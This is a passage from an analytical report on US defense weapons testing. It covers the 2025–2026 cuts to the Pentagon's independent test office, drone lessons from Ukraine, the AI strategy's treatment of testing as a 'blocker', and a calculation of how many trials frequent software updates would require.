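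The Army has since tested the network often. It planned an exercise every month with the 4th Infantry Division between August 2025 and March 2026, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). After one in early 2026, the Army's testers reported progress in every layer of the system. But they also reported that the exercise had not pushed its communications links to full capacity, and they left trials with degraded communications and a review of the system's vulnerabilities for later events. GAO approved of how the Army collected soldiers' feedback but criticized it for lacking a detailed schedule or an estimate of the lifetime cost, even though it wanted the network in 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

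By the summer of 2026, security teams were continuously scanning new software as it joined the network, and monitoring tools had quarantined one application that behaved oddly. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a large exercise in the Mojave Desert where some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform and others kept whiteboard maps as backups. Troops using an earlier version had found that they had to type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, a problem that a security scan would not have caught, and commanders had pushed the vendors to change it. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called the system "ready but not done." The Army has asked for $4 billion for it in fiscal year 2027.

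### Learning in Ukraine

Anduril's blog post cited Ukraine as proof that the company's way of working suits modern war. When a Ukrainian unit finds that its drones lose their way after the Russians change their jamming, it tells the maker, whose engineers may be working alongside it. The engineers collect flight data, find the cause and change the software or a component. The unit flies the new version on its next missions and reports back, and the process repeats when the Russians adapt. A software change can go through this cycle in days or weeks. Ukraine's defense ministry approves a drone model for service before buying it centrally, though units also get drones through volunteers and their own funds.

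Redesigning an aircraft takes longer, as Anduril learned with Ghost, the predecessor of Ghost X. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company sent about 40 Ghosts early in the war, that they struggled against Russian electronic warfare, and that Anduril had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could ruin a flight plan. Prior replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at first. Ghost X reached the front in December 2023, nearly two years into the war. Anduril says Ghost X met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic-warfare tests, so the company's best example of learning in combat also involved government testing.

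Altius's record in Ukraine is harder to judge. Ukrainian forces reportedly stopped using it in 2024. Yet Luckey said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Britain's defense ministry, which arranged a later delivery, said the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them. Ukraine's armed forces would not comment, citing secrecy laws. Anduril has said that jamming early in the war limited many drones to hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. Without a later figure for comparison, it is unclear how far the updates solved this problem.

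Foreign firms also made only a small share of Ukraine's drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, said in November 2024 that Ukrainian manufacturers had made 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front that year. The figure measures quantity, which depends on price and supply as much as on quality. But it means that Ukraine's success with drones is little evidence about American ones.

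### How far the lesson carries

Combat quickly reveals common failures. If jamming brings down half of a unit's drones, the unit knows within a day. But a unit that flies fifty drone flights will probably never see a fault that appears once in a thousand, and one that does may think the Russians caused it. Feedback from combat also depends on somebody noticing the failure. Operators can usually tell when a drone misses, but if its software mistakes a civilian truck for a military one and hits it, the video may appear to show a successful strike. When a rare fault occurs in a reconnaissance drone, the unit loses one aircraft, but if a weapon selects its own targets, someone has to look for rare faults before it is used.

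Ukraine also has reasons to accept risks that a country at peace does not. Its soldiers often have to choose between an unreliable drone and none, and they can count the people who die while they wait for a better one. The United States could face the same choice in a war, so the reformers are right that its peacetime standards may be too cautious for some weapons. Unreliability is also easier to tolerate when drones are very cheap. At a hit rate of 10 to 15 percent, a unit uses seven to ten drones for each hit. At Kumar's figure of $150,000 to $200,000 for an American drone, each hit would cost between $1 million and $2 million.

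Lessons from one enemy may not apply to another. Ghost struggled at first because Anduril's plans for the drone did not hold up against Ukrainian terrain and Russian jamming. Taiwan's army, which received 131 Anduril drones in 2025, would fly them over different terrain against China. Some of what engineers learned in Ukraine will surely carry over, such as how to navigate without satellites. But a drone closely adapted to Russian jamming may have weaknesses that only Chinese jamming would expose. Operational testers can look for these weaknesses before a war, although they have to guess what China would use.

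## The 2025 and 2026 cuts in independent testing

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions, not required by law, that made it harder to deploy weapons rapidly. He gave officials seven days to end the office's contractor support, though it could ask for contractors again after 60 days. He estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

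Hegseth later testified that the cuts were a response to years of needless delay. The studies of late programs provide little evidence for that claim, though they don't settle whether the planned tests were too long. Hegseth's internal review may have examined that question, but the Pentagon has not given the review to Congress. In a letter released in August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, were still asking for the analysis behind the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

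Anonymous sources told Defense News of another motive for the cuts, according to a story on the Military Times website. Raymond O'Toole, then the office's acting director, had decided to add Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system, to the oversight list. Officials feared this would slow the project and raise its cost, and they complained to the White House. One source said the office heard that the program "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump." The Pentagon denied that the cuts were connected to Golden Dome.

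The rest of the evidence is mixed. Golden Dome's estimated cost of $175 billion is far above the level at which the law requires DOT&E's oversight, so O'Toole's decision was hardly provocative in itself. In August 2025 the office dropped several missile-warning programs that Golden Dome might use, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) noted in an earlier letter. But DOT&E also created a new space unit and restored its staff faster than that of most other units, which would be a strange thing to do if the aim were to keep testers away from Golden Dome.

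### How big the cuts were

Published staffing totals differ because they start from different counts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites GAO's June 2026 review of the reorganization for a figure of 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* gives a figure of about 94 civilian and military staff, plus 100 to 200 contractors. The posts in GAO's table add up to only 89, perhaps because the table omits two directorates that the reorganization abolished.

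Sources also differ on the number of programs under oversight. GAO compared fiscal years, while Warren and Norcross started from the 251 programs the Pentagon reported in early August 2025. Their October letter gives the number removed as 94 in one place and 99 in another. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, says the list fell to 152.

| What the source counts | Source | Before | After |
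|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | Breaking Defense | 126 | 30 |
| Civilian posts by division | GAO | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Civilian and military staff | Air & Space Forces Magazine | 94 | 46 |
| Programs under oversight, fiscal 2024 and 2025 | GAO | 265 | 173 |
| Programs under oversight, August 2025 | POGO | 251 | 152 |

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) confirms the figure of 173 for September 30, 2025. The office merged some entries that year, so the total depends partly on what it counts as a single program. Breaking Defense describes 173 as the number before the removals, but in GAO's table it is the number left afterward.

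Some programs left the list because they were canceled, were merged or had finished testing, so the drop of 92 overstates the loss of scrutiny. DOT&E removed others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Warren and Norcross objected to the removal of the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is to replace some of the Army's Black Hawk helicopters. The Army was trying to speed up that program before testing was complete, when an outside check is most useful.

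### Fewer people, more programs

GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee even the shorter list of programs. DOT&E's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, said they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know. They described gaps in electronic warfare, the field in which cheap drones most often fail. They also lost access to the central store of test data for about two months when a support contract was stopped, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, ran the store.

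The officers warned that weapons could now reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They were describing their own workload just after colleagues had lost their jobs, and people in that position rarely say their office is better off. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault the smaller office missed, but such a case would be hard to find so soon, especially if nobody had documented the fault.

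Action officers feared that the services could use the middle tier of acquisition, the quick track for prototypes and rapid fielding, to avoid operational tests. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programs. By February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programs.

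### Could the services' own testers fill the gap?

The Pentagon said the reorganization showed greater trust in the services. That is reasonable, because the services' test agencies already run the operational tests. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and Pentagon weapons buyer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that DOT&E's scope had grown over the years and that some scaling back might make sense. He called the office valuable but burdensome.

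Kendall also said that Congress saw DOT&E as an "honest broker," and other former officials feared losing that role. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, said a program's managers or builders might not tell you whether it had been tested properly. He doubted that the Air Force's test center had the clout to get a problem fixed. Greg Zacharias, once DOT&E's chief scientist, predicted that the reduced office would "unquestionably fail."

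DOT&E's influence with the services depends partly on rank. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equivalent to two-star generals in their dealings with the services. The reorganization abolished those posts and gave their duties to lower-ranking action officers. The services may not be able to spare people to take over the work, and Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth how his plans accounted for the services' own cuts in testing. A system such as Golden Dome, which has to work across several services, may also be too much for any one service's testers.

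Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth had appointed to run DOT&E, presents the changes as an opportunity in the office's annual report, which he signed in March 2026. Quade wants to break down the divisions between contractor, developmental and operational testing and to use data from every stage, including from early versions that troops already have. DOT&E also plans to work with companies to build diagnostics into software so that faults show up sooner. Much of this matches what the Defense Science Board and GAO had recommended. But combining tests requires testers who join a program early and understand its technology, and DOT&E had just lost many of them.

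The same report shows that testing was still finding many problems. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E judged 4 of 11 systems (36 percent) operationally effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years, and 3 of 13 (23 percent) suitable, compared with 48 percent. The decline may be chance because there were so few systems, and survivability results improved. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations, the office could not fully assess performance because early tests or early fielding had produced too little data. The cuts came eight months into that fiscal year, so the office's output is little evidence of what the smaller staff can do.

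LaPlante had explained that DOT&E gets results because the press picks up its annual report and Congress pays attention. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of those reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a security measure, although POGO found the files still on the site in mid-August and made its own copies available. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that lawmakers were demanding an explanation. Warren and Norcross pointed out that the reports were already unclassified and that the law requires an unclassified version for Congress.

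### What Congress did

Some Republicans were concerned about the cuts, as Democrats were. In June 2025 the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee asked Hegseth to explain them, citing an "increasing need" for independent operational testing (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). The tone was milder at the July confirmation hearing for Amy Henninger, the administration's nominee for director, where the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) described the goal as "rightsizing" the workforce.

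The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 did not restore the lost posts. Section 904 requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, and to provide for contracts with federally funded research centers such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. How much is enough is open to argument. Lawmakers also attached an instruction to the 2026 appropriations act that gave DOT&E 60 days to report on how the reorganization had affected testing, but it had not done so by May 2026.

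The authorization act also contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed up adoption, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*. One creates a committee of senior officials to set policy for evaluating AI. Others authorize a sandbox, where developers can test systems safely, and a team from across the department to evaluate AI models. By August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for setting up both, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*.

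### Testing as a "blocker"

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on January 9, 2026, as a memo from Hegseth. Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers," he listed testing and certification among the obstacles to eliminate, along with security approvals, contracting, hiring and restrictions on data sharing. He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. He also told the Pentagon's AI office to get the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release.

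Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment, which in AI usually means that a system does what its designers and users intend. The memo sets the same 30-day goal for chatbots that draft staff memos and software that selects targets. He is probably right about the chatbots, because a person can correct a bad draft. Whether he is right about targeting software depends on how often it is wrong and whether anyone has time to notice.

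The strategy still calls for constant field experiments, better simulation, and feedback from operators within days. This approach reflects the reformers' argument about learning faster than a rival, and it suits tools whose mistakes are easy to see and do little harm.

The board cannot waive an act of Congress. A major program must still complete operational testing under a DOT&E-approved plan before full production, and some weapons must also undergo live-fire tests. The law also establishes DOT&E's independence and requires it to report to Congress. Most of the Pentagon's other testing rules are internal policy, which the board could waive under the memo's wording. That appears to include much of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Testing therefore has the strongest legal protection for expensive ships and aircraft, and the weakest for cheap drones and commercial AI models, which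 may never qualify as major programs.

Jessica Tillipman, a law professor at George Washington University, points out that the memo does not require anything to make up for a waived safeguard, such as closer monitoring after deployment. Kirkland (2026), in *Professor*, also reports her concern about a clause allowing "any lawful use," which Hegseth wants in every contract for AI services. She argues that the clause would make the government justify adding oversight, including audit rights and testing obligations. Her critique is persuasive because the soundness of a waiver depends on the judgment of the official who grants it, and the Pentagon has been losing the contracting and testing staff who could advise that official.

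Kane and Chaudhry credit the Pentagon with removing barriers that should have gone long ago, but they name no waiver that the board has granted. Their best example of a real obstacle is the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. This approval can take 12 to 18 months, by which time a commercial model may be several versions out of date. They would make provisional approval the default but keep a separate, independent check on whether the model does what its vendor claims, since a secure model can still identify the wrong building.

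They find the Pentagon weakest at that check. It relies heavily on vendors' own benchmarks, and the office responsible for AI assurance has lost staff. In a presidential memorandum in June 2026, Trump repeated the one-month target and called for standard testing methods, but he did not assign the assurance work to an office or fund it. Central Command had already used the AI model Claude, through Palantir's Maven targeting system, to help generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first day of that year's campaign against Iran. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024, when it correctly identified 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent. Kane and Chaudhry note that the gap may since have closed, but nobody outside the program can tell.

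### How many trials would a monthly update need?

A simple calculation shows why fast updates are hard to test. If a weapon works on a fraction R of its attempts, the chance that it works n times in a row is R multiplied by itself n times. Testers who want confidence C that reliability is at least R need a run of successes so long that a less reliable weapon would achieve it with a probability of no more than 1 − C. If they allow no failures, the number of trials is

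n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

To show 95 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, testers need 59 trials without a failure. At the same confidence, they need 299 to show 99 percent reliability and 2,995 to show 99.9 percent. If the software changes every 30 days and each change voids all the earlier evidence, they would have to run about two trials a day for 95 percent reliability, ten a day for 99 percent and 100 a day for 99.9 percent.

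Even a good weapon may fail such a test. A drone that works 99.5 percent of the time would have only about a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. Testers could allow one failure, but would then need 473 trials to reach the same confidence.

This case is deliberately harsh. The 30-day rule concerns new commercial models, few weapons will take on a new model every month, and many uses do not need 99 percent reliability. But the formula also assumes that trials are independent and that test conditions represent combat, and neither assumption is safe. More than a dozen Anduril boats stopped during an exercise because of one software fault, so their failures were not independent. A drone's 299 successes in clear weather would be little evidence of its reliability under jamming. If testers had to show 99 percent reliability separately in each of four conditions, they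 would need 1,196 trials, or about 40 a day.

Cheap drones make large numbers of trials affordable. If every trial destroyed a drone, 299 trials would cost about $3 million at $10,000 per drone, but about $45 million at $150,000. Repeating the trials for twelve updates a year would cost over half a billion dollars with the more expensive drone. The actual cost would be lower because many drones would survive to fly again. But cheaper drones don't relieve the shortage of test ranges, realistic jammers and people to analyze the data, and DOT&E calls for more investment in all three in its annual report.

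Simulation avoids some of those limits, since a computer can run thousands of engagements overnight. But the results depend on how accurate the model is, and a fault that the programmers left out will not appear no matter how many times they run it. Testers still need live trials to check the simulation. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E rejected one test plan and one master plan because the programs had not set aside enough resources for those checks.

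Testers can also reuse evidence. A new version of the target-recognition software does not change the airframe or the warhead, so earlier trials of those parts still count. Testers can run the new software on recorded video from past flights and compare its results with the old version's. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends a standard framework for such repeated comparisons. But it is hard to know what an update has left unchanged. Retraining a neural network to recognize a new kind of truck can make it worse at recognizing an old one, and developers who use the same test videos every month may end up with software that does well only on those videos.
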